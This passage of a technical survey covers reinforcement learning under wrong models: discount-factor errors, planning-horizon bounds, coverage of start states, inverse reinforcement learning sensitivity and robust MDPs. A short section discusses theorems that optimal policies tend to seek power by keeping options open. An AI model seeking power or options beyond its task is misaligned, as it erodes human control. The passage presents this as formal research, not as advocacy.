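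Their proof that no policy leaves the set also yields a case in which an error in the discount factor exactly cancels an error in the transition model. Suppose that in reality every move fails with probability 8/9, leaving the agent where it was to collect the same reward again, and that the model omits these delays. If the true discount factor is 0.9, the planner should use 0.5. Every policy's value in the real environment at 0.9 is five times its value in the model at 0.5, so the two rank all policies identically. If the planner used 0.9 in the model, it would give later rewards too much weight, because the model reaches them too soon.

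Errors from limited data rarely cancel so neatly. For these, Jiang and colleagues prove a bound with two terms. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and are known, and that the model comes from n observations of each action in each state. With N for the number of policies in the set, S for the number of states and A for the number of actions, the planner's loss is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

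(γ_eval − γ) / ((1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ)) + [2 / (1 − γ)²] × √( ln(2SAN/δ) / 2n ).

The first term is the loss from planning with a shorter horizon, which would occur even with a perfect model. It equals the true horizon 1/(1 − γ_eval) minus the planner's horizon 1/(1 − γ), so it is zero when the two are equal. The second term is the loss from errors in the model. It grows with the square of the planner's horizon, as in the simulation lemma, and with the logarithm of the number of policies, and it shrinks with more data. The sum is usually lowest at a γ between 0 and γ_eval.

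The bound is more useful for explaining the pattern than for predicting the size of the loss. One example has ten states, two actions, γ_eval = 0.99, δ = 0.05 and N fixed at 1,024. With 1,000 observations of each action in each state, the bound is lowest at a horizon of about 3 steps, where it allows a loss of 98.5 out of a possible 100. With a million observations of each, it is lowest at about 96 steps, where it still allows a loss of 52.

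Their experiments show a much larger benefit than these figures suggest. They drew 1,000 random MDPs with ten states and two actions, and for each they built models from 5, 10, 20 or 50 short trajectories of random actions. In these experiments they also estimated the rewards from data. Planning loss was U-shaped in γ. It fell at first because the planner took more of the future into account, then rose because errors in the model had more effect on the plan. More data lowered the whole curve and moved its minimum to a higher γ. Averaged over all the MDPs, the best planning factor was far below the true value of 0.99 for every amount of data. When they measured each policy's value in the faulty model, it kept rising with γ, so a planner can't detect the loss from its own model alone.

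No fixed discount factor was best for every amount of data, but engineers can choose one by cross-validation, planning on one part of the data and testing on the rest. In the experiments, this performed nearly as well as the best fixed factor at each data size. It can still lead to a poor choice, because a model built from a small test set also misjudges policies.

A similar pattern appeared when the model was accurate but the planner could only sample from it. In RockSample, a game in which a rover searches for valuable rocks, Jiang and colleagues varied how many steps ahead the planner looked. An intermediate depth scored highest, and the best depth increased as the planner sampled 5,000, 20,000 and then 100,000 trajectories. In *POMRL* (Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues, 2022), the planner's model combines data from the current task with knowledge of related tasks, and the best planning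 horizon gets longer as this knowledge improves.

The loss from a short planning horizon also depends on how much actions affect the next state. Jiang, Singh and Tewari, in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, study accurate models and look for features that limit this loss. One is the largest L1 difference between the next-state probabilities of any two actions in the same state. If it is zero, actions affect only the immediate reward, and a planner that ignores the future loses nothing. Suppose it is 0.1, the values of any two states differ by at most 1 at γ = 0.9, and γ_eval is 0.99. Planning with γ = 0.9 then loses at most about 7.6, while the general bound in the 2015 paper is 90.

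Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, criticise the 2015 bound for ignoring this kind of structure. They measure short-sightedness against the Blackwell discount factor instead, so lowering γ counts as harmful only when it changes the policy. Their results favour short horizons especially when the agent sees only part of the state. But a low discount factor is not safe in general. It alone causes the failure in Denis's example, where the model is accurate and the walk is long.

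### Time limits that the agent cannot see

Many simulators end every episode after a fixed number of steps, whereas under discounting the chance of ending is the same at every step. With a fixed limit, the best action can depend on how many steps remain, and an agent that cannot observe that number has to treat different situations alike.

When the delivery robot's bridge is 90% safe, it is worth 7 and the road is worth 7.2. If the simulator stops right after the robot's choice, the bridge is better, because the road's reward would come one step later. A robot with a clock would take the bridge on the last step and the road at all other times. A robot without one must always make the same choice, and the bridge has the higher average value once about 3% of its decisions fall on the last step. The robot will then still take the bridge in a real job with no deadline, and fall on one trip in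 ten.

The remedy depends on whether the time limit is part of the task. If it is, adding the number of remaining steps to the state makes the process Markov again. If the limit only exists to keep training episodes short, the learning algorithm should add its own estimate of the return the agent would have received after the cut-off, rather than treat the cut-off as the end of the task. For example, a state that gives a reward of 1 per step forever has a value of 100 at γ = 0.99. If episodes stop after 100 steps and the algorithm counts nothing beyond that, the return from that state, averaged over all the steps of an episode, is only about 37.

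Deadlines can also apply to part of a task. In one task from Samiei and colleagues, a jackpot worth 36 points disappears after 2,116 steps, while smaller rewards worth 4 points in total remain until the episode ends. The agent's state includes only its position and the direction it faces, so its value estimates in a given state are the same whether or not the jackpot is still there. No discount factor can supply the missing information. With their method, which blends estimates from ten discount factors, the agent learned to reach the jackpot in every run but collected the smaller rewards less reliably. The researchers suspect that too little time remained.

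### Keeping options open

The discount factor also affects whether an agent gains from keeping its options open. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, prove that in certain environments most reward functions favour doing so, for example by avoiding a state that the agent can never leave. "Most" here means that if we take any reward function that depends only on the state and shuffle its values among the states in every possible way, at least as many of the shuffled versions favour the action with more options as favour the alternative.

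The theorem requires a symmetry in the environment, and the kind of symmetry determines which discount factors the theorem covers. Suppose the two actions lead to separate parts of the environment, and the futures after one action include a step-by-step copy of all the futures after the other, with only the states renamed. The result then holds for every discount factor. If the copy exists only among the states where the agent can end up in the long run, the result holds in the limit as the discount factor γ approaches 1.

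For example, suppose an agent can either enter state A and stay there forever, or enter state B for one step and then choose to stay forever in C or D. The rewards 1, 0.99, 0.9 and 0 can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways. With a discount factor above 0.99, entering B is best in 16 of these cases, because C and D give two chances of a good final state and A gives only one. At γ = 0.5, entering B is best in only 10 cases, because a low reward in B often outweighs the benefit of choosing later.

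A planner with too high a discount factor can therefore keep options open when the task doesn't justify it. Suppose that A gives a reward of 0.99, B gives 0 and the better of C and D gives 1. If the true discount factor is 0.9, the agent should enter A, which is worth 9.9 against 9 for B. A planner that uses 0.995 enters B. The theorem is about optimal policies, so we need experiments to find out whether trained systems with altered horizons behave this way.

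### Why a perfect planner can ignore start states

Wrong start states don't harm an exact planner because its policy is uniformly optimal, meaning optimal from every start state. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, trace the existence of a uniformly optimal policy to a 1959 theorem of Bellman and Dreyfus. Such a policy exists because switching to a better action in one state never lowers the value of another, so the planner never has to weigh start states against each other by their probability.

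The argument assumes that the policy can choose separately in every state. Suppose that the delivery robot has no camera, so it cannot read the sign beside the bridge. If an open bridge is safe 95% of the time, taking the bridge is worth 8.5 when it is open and −20 when it is closed. The road is worth 7.2, so the bridge is better only if it is closed on fewer than about 4.6% of days. The best policy now depends on the start-state distribution, and even an exact planner can choose badly if it has the wrong closure rate. Uniform optimality can also fail when the transition probabilities are uncertain.

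### States that training never reaches

Policy gradient methods, a large family of learning algorithms, repeatedly adjust the probability of each action in the direction that raises the return fastest. If a table lists these probabilities separately for each state, the effect of a small change is

∂V / ∂π(a | s) = d(s) Q(s, a) / (1 − γ),

where π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s, Q(s, a) is the value of taking that action and then following the policy, and d(s) is the discounted share of time that the agent spends in s. If training never reaches s, d(s) is zero and so is the whole expression, however bad the agent's behaviour there may be.

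This happens to a robot that can read the sign but trains only with the bridge open. If it uses a table and starts with even odds, it will still have even odds at the closed bridge after any amount of training, and its average return there will be −6.4. When half of real episodes begin with the bridge closed, its regret is 6.8. A robot that uses a neural network has no separate entry for the closed bridge, so training with the bridge open also changes what it does when the bridge is closed. If it learned to ignore the sign, its regret is 13.6, as before.

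States that are hard to reach can cause the same problem. Agarwal and colleagues describe a chain in which one of four actions leads forward and the only reward is at the far end. If the agent chooses the forward action less than a quarter of the time in every state, the gradient of the start state's value is at most (1/3)^(H/4) for a chain of H + 2 states with H large. For H = 600 this is less than 10⁻⁷¹, although the policy's value is at least 75 below the best policy's. An algorithm that stops when the gradient is small would stop at once. Agarwal and colleagues point out that algorithms that deliberately seek out unfamiliar states, such as Kearns and Singh's, solve the chain in reasonable time, so the chain isn't inherently hard.

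### The mismatch coefficient

The mismatch coefficient measures how badly training covers the states that matter. It is the largest ratio, over all states, of how often the optimal policy visits a state in the true environment to how often the agent visits it in training. If D is this coefficient, Agarwal and colleagues prove that

loss in the true environment ≤ D × G,

where G is the largest improvement that the gradient still promises in training. A small G normally signals that training is finished. The bound adds that this is reliable only if D is small too.

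Now suppose the bridge starts closed in one training episode in 1,000 but in half of real episodes. If we count only the states in which the robot has a choice, D is 0.5/0.001 = 500. A robot that ignores the sign loses 27.2 each time the bridge is closed, because it gets −20 instead of 7.2. In training, this loss averages 0.0272 per episode, which is easy to miss. The bound on the real loss per episode is 500 × 0.0272 = 13.6, which is exactly what the robot loses on average. If the bridge is never closed in training, D is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

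Agarwal and colleagues also give a version that needs only the training start states. It replaces the agent's visits with the start-state probabilities and multiplies the bound by the horizon 1/(1 − γ). In their theorem, the number of updates that their simplest algorithm needs grows with the square of this second coefficient. A more elaborate algorithm, the natural policy gradient, avoids this dependence when it uses a table and exact gradients, but their proof leaves out states that the agent cannot reach from its training start states.

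Designers can keep the coefficient finite by starting some episodes in every state. *On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) notes that the coefficient is at most the number of states if all start states are equally likely. This bound is useful when there are few states but weak for a robot with a camera, because the number of possible images is practically unlimited.

The theory also suggests that the true start states are not always the best ones for training. Starting from states that the optimal policy passes through can work better, because some of them are close to the goal and easy to learn from. In *A State-Distribution Matching Approach to Non-Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Sharma, Ahmad and Finn tested this on a simulated table-tidying task. They evaluated every agent from the usual start states, but the agents that trained from states sampled from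 the optimal policy learned faster and ended up nearly 18% better. The deliberately wrong start-state distribution helped because it covered more of the states that mattered. Designers seldom know the optimal policy's states in advance, so Sharma and colleagues used a few demonstrations of the task as a substitute.

Most policy gradient software has a milder mismatch. In theory, a visit at step t should count with weight γᵗ, but common programs give all recorded visits the same weight. *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proves that agents with a separate table entry for each state and action still converge to the best possible return. It also proves that, as γ approaches 1, the gap between the discounted and equally weighted state frequencies shrinks at least as fast as 1 − γ.

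The wrong weights can even help. For one common kind of table, and with a single best action in each state, they multiply the remaining error late in training by the average, over all states, of the correct frequency divided by the one used. If two states have correct frequencies of 0.8 and 0.2 but the method uses 0.6 and 0.4, the factor is about 0.92, so the error is about 8% smaller than with the correct weights. The uncorrected method also sometimes learned faster at low discount factors in the paper's neural-network experiments, though not in every task.

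Their proofs assume that every state has some chance of being a start state, so the wrong weights can slow learning in a state but never stop it. This assumption fails for a robot that never encounters a closed bridge in training.

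## Theorems on inferring goals through a wrong environment model

So far the agent has had the correct reward and has lost return only by planning or learning badly. An agent that infers the reward from a person's behaviour also needs an environment model to do so, and errors in that model can cause errors in the inferred reward. The simulation lemma limits how much a small error in the transition probabilities can harm a plan, but in general there is no such limit on how much it can distort an inferred reward.

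### Working back from behaviour to a reward

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behaviour, to a 2000 paper by Ng and Russell. They wanted to use the method to model how humans and animals learn, and to give artificial agents a reward that makes them succeed at a task.

A behavioural model is an assumption about how a person's reward determines their policy. The simplest is that people always take a best action. The Boltzmann-rational model allows for mistakes by making the probability of action a in state s proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)), where Q(s, a) is the value of taking a and acting optimally afterwards. The temperature parameter β sets how reliably the person picks the better action. A third model, maximum causal entropy, assumes that people maximise their reward plus a bonus for randomness.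 All three need transition probabilities and a discount factor, because the value of an action depends on both.

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) asked how inaccurate the inferred reward can be when these inputs are slightly wrong. This matters in practice because published estimates of how people discount the future vary widely.

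### Changes that behaviour does not reveal

Behaviour never determines a reward completely, because some changes to the reward leave the ordering of all policies as it was. One of them is potential shaping, which assigns a number Φ(s) to every state and replaces the reward R by

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The additions cancel over an episode. The agent gains an amount on entering a state and loses an amount on leaving it one step later, and discounting makes the two equal. Every policy's return from the start state s₀ therefore changes by the same amount, −Φ(s₀). The additions cancel only if the γ in the formula is also the discount factor in the return.

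The other change is S′-redistribution, which alters the rewards for different outcomes of an action but keeps their average. If the delivery robot's bridge is safe 80% of the time, rewards of 10 for a crossing and −20 for a fall average 4, as do rewards of 0 for a crossing and 20 for a fall. If the bridge is safe 95% of the time, the first pair averages 8.5 and the second averages 1. Whether two sets of rewards are equivalent therefore depends on the dynamics.

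Two rewards order all policies the same way exactly when they differ only by some combination of shaping, redistribution and multiplication by a positive constant. Shaping and redistribution are the only changes to the reward that leave Boltzmann-rational and maximum-causal-entropy behaviour the same. With the right environment model and temperature, an algorithm that uses either behavioural model therefore recovers the correct ordering of policies, although not the exact reward.

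### Measuring the error

Skalse and Abate measure the difference between two rewards by their STARC distance. They replace each reward with the one of smallest Euclidean length among all those that differ from it by shaping and redistribution, then scale that to length 1. The STARC distance is half the straight-line distance between the two results. It is 0 if the rewards order all policies the same way and 1 if they order them in opposite ways. A small distance guarantees a small regret, relative to the range of possible returns, when an agent optimises one reward in place of the other. The distance is defined for a particular discount factor and dynamics.

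Suppose an algorithm assumes one behavioural model while the person follows another. The assumed model is ε-robust to this error if every reward the algorithm could infer from the person's policy lies within a distance ε of the true reward. The definition also requires that the inferred reward would be within ε of the true reward if the person did follow the assumed model, and that the assumed model can explain every policy the person might follow.

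### Any error is enough

By Theorem 4 of the paper, if the assumed discount factor differs at all from the person's, no behavioural model that ignores potential shaping is ε-robust for any ε below 0.5. This requires only that the choice of action affects what happens next in at least one state. Theorem 5 gives the same result for transition probabilities and models that ignore S′-redistribution, even if the probabilities differ for only one state and action.

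The paper explains Theorem 4 with three states, to which we can add numbers. A courier can go straight to a customer or take a detour through a depot. Here are two possible rewards:

| | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| start to depot | 0 | 180 |
| depot to customer | 10 | −190 |
| start to customer | 8 | 8 |
| value of detour at γ = 0.9 | 9 | 9 |
| value of detour at γ = 0.91 | 9.1 | 7.1 |

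The second reward is the first after shaping with γ = 0.9 and Φ = 200 at the depot. A courier with a discount factor of 0.9 values the detour at 1 more than the direct route under either reward, so it takes the detour both times. At 0.91, the first reward favours the detour and the second favours the direct route. An observer who assumes 0.91 infers the same reward from both couriers because they behave identically, so it must be wrong about which route one of their rewards favours at 0.91.

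The general proof has the same structure. If two discount factors differ, some reward has no effect on behaviour at the first but does have an effect at the second. The same is true of its negative. At the second discount factor, these two rewards are a distance of 1 apart, so any single inferred reward is at least 0.5 from one of them. Skalse and Abate describe a distance of 0.5 as nearly orthogonal, but by their formula it corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, and orthogonal rewards are about 0.71 apart. An error of 0.5 is still large, because a reward that is indifferent between all policies is equally far from the truth.

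The example for Theorem 5 is a slippery grid. A person who steps right lands to the right, up and to the right, or down and to the right, with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 for each of these outcomes. Another gives −1 for landing directly to the right and 2 for each diagonal, which also averages 1. Steps to the left have the same rewards with opposite signs. The person behaves identically under both reward functions, but on a grid without slipping, the first gives a higher reward for going right and the second for going left.

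### An error that does no harm

A wrong temperature has no such effect, as Skalse and Abate had already proved in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Suppose a person picks the better of two actions three times as often as the other. Then β times the difference in value is ln 3, or about 1.1. An observer who assumes β is 1 infers a difference of 1.1, and one who assumes β is 2 infers 0.55. The mistake multiplies every reward by the same constant, so the ordering of policies is correct however wrong β is.

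### How far the result reaches

The theorems describe the worst case over all possible rewards, and those rewards can be strange. In the courier example, reversing a preference of about 1 takes payments of 180 and −190. If the discount factor were wrong by 0.001 instead of 0.01, the offsetting payments would have to exceed 900. Few couriers have such preferences, but capping the size of rewards does not restore the guarantee, because the STARC distance ignores scale and the same example works with every reward divided by 100.

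The inferred reward still explains the behaviour it was inferred from. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.91 and then plans with it will favour the same route as the courier, because the errors in the reward and the planner offset each other. Problems arise when engineers correct the discount factor but keep the reward, or use the reward in an environment with different dynamics.

Even a perfect environment model doesn't meet this standard. Skalse and Abate prove that no continuous behavioural model, including the two noisy ones, is robust to arbitrarily small changes in the observed policy. A person with a very weak preference behaves almost exactly like one with the opposite preference, yet their rewards are a distance of 1 apart. Any finite sample of behaviour contains errors of this size. The theorems therefore rule out a guarantee that covers every reward, but they don't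 establish how often inference fails for the rewards people have.

Restricting the candidate rewards can help. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) describes a common restriction, which fixes the reward of one reference action in each state. Suppose the observer knows that the direct route has a reward of 8 and the leg from depot to customer has a reward of 10, and works out from the courier's noisy choices that the detour is worth 1 more than the direct route. If the observer uses a discount factor of 0.91 instead of the correct 0.9, it infers a reward of −0.1 for the first leg of the detour instead of the correct 0, so the small mistake in the discount factor now causes only a small error in the reward.

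The true reward has to be among the candidates, though. If the observer fixes the reward for the second leg at 0 instead of 10, it infers 9 for the first leg, which explains the courier's choices perfectly. If the discount factor later falls to 0.5, the detour is worth 5 and the direct route 8, but under the inferred reward the detour is still worth 9.

With no restriction, the worst case can be unboundedly bad. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) gives an example in which an agent must carry demonstrated behaviour over to a new environment. Whatever policy the agent chooses there, some reward that fits the demonstrations makes that policy arbitrarily bad.

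Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove a more hopeful theorem in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They show that the error in the inferred reward is at most a constant times the error in the predicted policy, if the policies are strongly log-concave in the reward's parameters. Roughly, this means that raising a parameter cannot make an action first less attractive and then more attractive again. They report that many natural human biases satisfy this condition in their experiments. Skalse and Abate object that the condition is opaque, and that the bound uses the plain distance between reward parameters, which can be tiny even for two rewards with opposite orderings. Experiments give some support to the hopeful view. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Chan and colleagues found in 2021 that wrong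 behavioural models can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that the errors shrink as the models improve.

Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 that an algorithm cannot reliably learn both the person's beliefs and the reward from behaviour alone by looking for the simplest joint explanation. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) instead trains on examples of behaviour paired with the reward behind it, which requires cases where the reward is already known.

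### Imitation under mismatched dynamics

If the aim is only to perform well, the reward need not be right. Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, study a learner that sees how often an expert visits each state, but whose own environment has different dynamics. The learner looks for a reward whose noisy best policy produces the same visits. Compared with a learner whose expert acted in the learner's own environment, it loses at most

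γR_max ε / (1 − γ)²,

where ε is the L1 error in the transition probabilities and R_max the largest absolute reward.

This is consistent with Theorem 5. The rewards here depend only on the state, so a policy's return depends only on how often it visits each state. Two policies with similar visit frequencies have similar returns, even if the learner has inferred the wrong reward. The bound requires that some policy in the learner's environment can match the expert's visit frequencies.

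Matching the expert's state visits can still make the learner reproduce the expert's accidents. In one of their examples, one action leads to a good state, with reward 1 per step forever, and another leads to a bad state, with reward −1 per step. The expert always takes the good action, but in the expert's environment that action leads to the bad state 10% of the time. In the learner's environment it never fails, so the learner takes the bad action 10% of the time to match the expert's visits. With γ = 0.9, the learner's expected discounted return is 7.2, whereas always taking the good action would give 9.

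The robust method of Viano and colleagues adds an imaginary opponent that takes control with a fixed probability and makes the worst possible move. If that probability is 10%, the opponent accounts for all the visits to the bad state, so the learner can take the good action every time. The loss disappears, but only because 10% is also the true failure rate. Their general bound for the robust method is looser than the one for the ordinary method.

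They tested it in four grid worlds and in a fifth grid where the reward depends on nearby coloured objects. The expert's moves went to a random cell up to 20% of the time, and the learner's up to 10%. The ordinary method got worse as the mismatch grew, while the robust one stayed close to the performance of a learner that knew the true reward. The robust method did slightly worse than the ordinary one in some cases where the expert's environment had little noise. The main comparison used the best of four opponent strengths, which would be harder to choose without the true reward to test against. Performance again declined steadily with the mismatch when the opponent was too weak, and dropped a little when it was too strong.

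### Evidence from more than one environment

Potential shaping can change the reward without changing the expert's behaviour, and these changes differ between environments, so demonstrations from several environments can narrow down the reward. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner choose the dynamics in which the expert performs. After trying each available environment in turn, the learner picks the one that should reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. They prove that the loss across these environments shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the number of demonstrations. In any other environment, there may be a further loss that more demonstrations cannot remove, because none of the training environments reveals the parts of the reward that cause it.

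Their experiments used sets of ten random environments with 20 states each. After 100 demonstrations, they measured the worst loss over 1,000 unseen environments. When the ten environments differed by similar amounts, learning the reward in only one of them gave a worst loss of 0.18, and cycling through all ten reduced this to 0.03. When some of the ten were nearly redundant, the worst loss was 0.20 with cycling and 0.13 when the learner chose the environments. In a maze task, the learner often chose mazes with no path to the goals. The expert wandered at random in these mazes, which showed that all the cells it could reach were worth the same.

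This partly answers Skalse and Abate, whose proofs rely on rewards that produce identical behaviour. But Villin and colleagues assume that the learner knows every environment's dynamics exactly and that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, so they do not show what happens when the dynamics are slightly wrong.

*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) allows a wrong environment model, but its algorithm learns from people's comparisons of whole trajectories, so it needs no assumption about how people plan. The algorithm uses the environment model only to estimate a hidden state, such as what a user intends. Zolnouri and Cayci prove that the reward error splits into one part that shrinks with more comparisons, another that depends on the model's error, and a third from a technical correction.

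The guarantee requires the hidden state's influence on later states to fade quickly. If observations are highly informative, the next-state probabilities from any two hidden states must overlap by more than about 75%. A user's lasting goal fails this condition because it stays the same from one step to the next.

### Users with mistaken beliefs about the environment

The reverse problem arises when the agent's model is right and the person's is wrong. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) starts from the outcomes a user wants, such as states to reach or avoid. The user writes a reward whose best policy would bring these about in the environment as the user imagines it. The agent optimises the same reward in the real environment, so the result may surprise the user.

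In their example, one switch leads to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one, but the user mistakes each switch for the other. The user will accept only a reward that favours the switch they believe is safe, and that reward sends the agent to the unsafe state. So no reward the user would endorse produces the outcome they want, although the agent could easily reach it.

The example works because the reward is attached to pressing the switches. A reward that the agent could collect for being in the safe state would give the right result in both models. Viano and colleagues use state-based rewards for much the same reason, since how good an action is depends on the dynamics.

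Mechergui and Sreedharan propose that the agent work out what the user may have expected. It finds the states that every optimal policy visits in the user's model, which may be goals, and the states that no optimal policy visits, which may be forbidden. It then looks for a policy in the real environment that visits the first set and avoids the second. If none exists, it asks the user about particular states. In five kinds of grid world with up to 144 cells, the method needed between 1.4 and 14.3 questions on average. A simplified version of inverse reward design, which treats the written reward as evidence about a single true reward, violated between 0.9 and 6 expectations on average.

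In these tests, the algorithm had an exact copy of the user's mistaken model, and a simulated user answered every question correctly. If the agent were wrong about the user's beliefs, it could leave a forbidden state off its list and never ask about it.

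## Robust optimisation with independent errors in each state

The theorems so far measure what an agent can lose by trusting one wrong model. An agent with the right reward can also prepare for model error by considering many possible models and choosing the policy with the best worst-case performance across them. In a robust MDP, the planner knows the states, actions, reward and discount factor, but knows only that the transition probabilities lie in an uncertainty set 𝒫.

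### A game against an adversary

The problem has the form of a game. The agent picks a policy π, and then an imaginary adversary picks transition probabilities P from 𝒫 to make the agent's return R(π, P) as low as possible. The agent looks for the policy that attains

max over π of [ min over P in 𝒫 of R(π, P) ].

The adversary provides a lower bound on the agent's return that holds whichever model in the set is true. Using it does not require believing that the world is hostile. The imaginary opponent in Viano and colleagues' work is a restricted version of this adversary, and robotics researchers train policies against learned adversaries.

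Grand-Clément traces robust MDPs to a 1973 paper. For an arbitrary uncertainty set, even finding the worst-case return of one fixed policy is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. The problem becomes manageable if errors in different states are independent. In *The Geometry of Robust Value Functions* (2022), Wang, Kumar and colleagues credit one form of this assumption to 2005 papers by Iyengar and by Nilim and El Ghaoui, and a less restrictive form to Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013).

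In the 2005 form, the adversary chooses the next-state probabilities separately for every state and action. The uncertainty set is then a product of smaller sets 𝒫(s, a), one for each state-action pair. Such a set is called (s,a)-rectangular because it contains every combination of members of the smaller sets, as a rectangle contains every combination of its permitted x and y coordinates. An s-rectangular set is a product of sets 𝒫(s), one for each state. The adversary still chooses independently in each state, but the probabilities for different actions in the same state can constrain each other.

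For example, suppose two bridges start from the same bank and a flood has closed exactly one of them. If the delivery robot does not know which one, its uncertainty set is s-rectangular, because all the uncertainty is in one state. The set is not (s,a)-rectangular, because an (s,a)-rectangular set would let the adversary close both bridges.

### The robust Bellman equation

With independent errors, the adversary can do its worst in each state without giving up anything elsewhere. The planner can therefore put the adversary's choice inside the Bellman equation. For an (s,a)-rectangular set this gives

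v(s) = maxₐ min Σ p(s′) [r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′)],

where the minimum is over all p in 𝒫(s, a) and the sum over all s′. For an s-rectangular set, the agent first chooses a probability for each action, and the adversary answers with one member of 𝒫(s) that covers all the actions:

v(s) = max min Σ π(a | s) P(s, a, s′) [r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′)],

where the maximum is over the action probabilities in s, the minimum over 𝒫(s), and the sum over all a and s′.

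Robust value iteration solves the equation by putting a guess for v into the right-hand side, taking the result as the next guess, and repeating. It works because the right-hand side is a contraction. Suppose two guesses differ by at most d in every state. For any fixed action and transition probabilities, the rewards are the same under both guesses and the expected values of the next state differ by at most d, so the results differ by at most γd. Taking the minimum over transition probabilities and then the maximum over actions cannot increase this bound. Each round therefore multiplies the distance to the solution by at most γ, and there can be only one solution.

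To see two rounds of this, take a machine that earns 10 per step when run gently and 11 when run hard. Once broken, it earns nothing. Run gently, it never breaks. Engineers have run it hard for 13 steps without a failure, so their best estimate of the chance of breaking is zero. But a machine with a 20% chance per step would also survive 13 steps about 5.5% of the time, so they let the adversary choose any chance from 0 to 20%. With γ = 0.9 and a first guess of 0, the value of the working machine develops as follows:

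| Round | Run gently | Run hard, worst case | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 11 | 11 |
| 2 | 10 + 0.9 × 11 = 19.9 | 11 + 0.9 × 0.8 × 11 = 18.92 | 19.9 |

Running hard looks better in the first round, when only the immediate reward counts, and worse from the second round on. The solution is 100, the value of running gently forever. The guess is 89 away from it after one round and 80.1 after two, exactly 0.9 times as far.

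An ordinary planner that uses the estimate of zero for the chance of breaking predicts 110 from running hard. If the true chance is 20%, the other end of the range, it will get 39.3. The robust planner gets 100 in either case, which is 10 less than the ordinary planner if the estimate is right and 60.7 more if the true chance is 20%. Running hard is the better choice only if the chance of breaking is below about 1.1%.

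### Robustness as a penalty

For some common sets, the adversary's best reply has a simple formula. Kumar, Levy and colleagues (2023), in *An Efficient Solution to s-Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes*, show that robust value iteration is then ordinary value iteration with a penalty. If 𝒫(s, a) contains all next-state probabilities within an L1 error ε of the estimate, the penalty for taking action a in state s is

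γ ε × (highest value of any state − lowest value of any state) / 2.

The adversary moves as much probability as it can, ε/2, from the best state to the worst. In the second round of the machine example, ε is 0.4 for running hard and the values range from 0 to 11, so the penalty is 1.98, which lowers the value of running hard from 20.9 to 18.92. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the penalty is at most γε/(2(1 − γ)), which is also the simulation lemma's limit on the damage from one step of error.

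The formula assumes that ε is small enough for all the resulting probabilities to be valid. Under that assumption, if ε is the same for every state and action, the penalty is too, so all values fall by the same amount and the best policy does not change. This type of robust planning therefore changes behaviour only when it treats some actions as less well understood than others, as with the machine.

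### When the best policy is random

With an (s,a)-rectangular set, some deterministic policy is always optimal, because the adversary's worst response to each action doesn't depend on what else the agent might do. With an s-rectangular set, the agent may have to randomise. If the robot earns 1 for choosing the open bridge and always chooses the same one, the adversary closes that bridge and the robot earns nothing. The adversary knows the policy but not how a coin will land, so a robot that chooses by tossing a coin earns 0.5 on average whichever bridge is closed.

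Kumar and colleagues show how much the agent should randomise. Suppose that three actions in a state have estimated values of 10, 9 and 2, and that the adversary can subtract a total of 3 from these values, divided in any way. The agent gets 7 if it always takes the best action. If it takes each of the best two half the time, the average is 9.5 and the adversary can lower it by only 1.5, which leaves 8. Taking all three equally often would give 6. For this kind of uncertainty set, the best policy gives equal probability to every action whose estimated value is above the robust value, which is 8 here.

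If an s-rectangular set is not convex, meaning that it leaves out some mixtures of its members, the best policy may depend on the history. Suppose the robot makes a delivery every second step, and one bridge is permanently closed. The robot can toss a coin for the first delivery, see whether the bridge it chose was open, and choose correctly from then on. In Grand-Clément's version of this problem, that policy has a worst-case return of 4.29 at γ = 0.9, against 2.37 for tossing a coin every time. The set becomes convex if the bridges may instead be open with probabilities p and 1 − p, for any p. The adversary can then set p to 0.5, which makes experience useless, and no policy guarantees more than 2.37. An s-rectangular problem with a convex set always has a best policy that depends only on the current state. An (s,a)-rectangular problem has one even if the set is not convex.

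### An adversary that can change its mind

So far the adversary has fixed the transition probabilities before the first step. But real transition probabilities can change over time, for example as machines wear out or rivers rise. A stronger adversary could choose them again at every step, after seeing the current state and everything that came before. For (s,a)-rectangular sets and convex s-rectangular sets, the best worst-case return is the same against either adversary.

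This holds because, once the agent's policy is fixed and depends only on the current state, the adversary faces an ordinary MDP. Its actions in state s are the members of 𝒫(s), and its reward is the negative of the agent's. Every such MDP has an optimal policy that makes the same choice each time it returns to a state. That policy consists of one set of transition probabilities for each state. Because the uncertainty set is rectangular, the combination belongs to 𝒫, so the adversary could have fixed it from the start.

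A robust policy therefore keeps its guarantee if the dynamics drift, as long as they stay inside the uncertainty set. For the same reason, it cannot improve its guarantee by learning, even if the true dynamics are fixed and a few trials would reveal them. The permanently closed bridge is an exception only because its uncertainty set is not convex. If an adversary could close a different bridge for each delivery, the guarantee in that example would also fall to 2.37.

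### What independence buys

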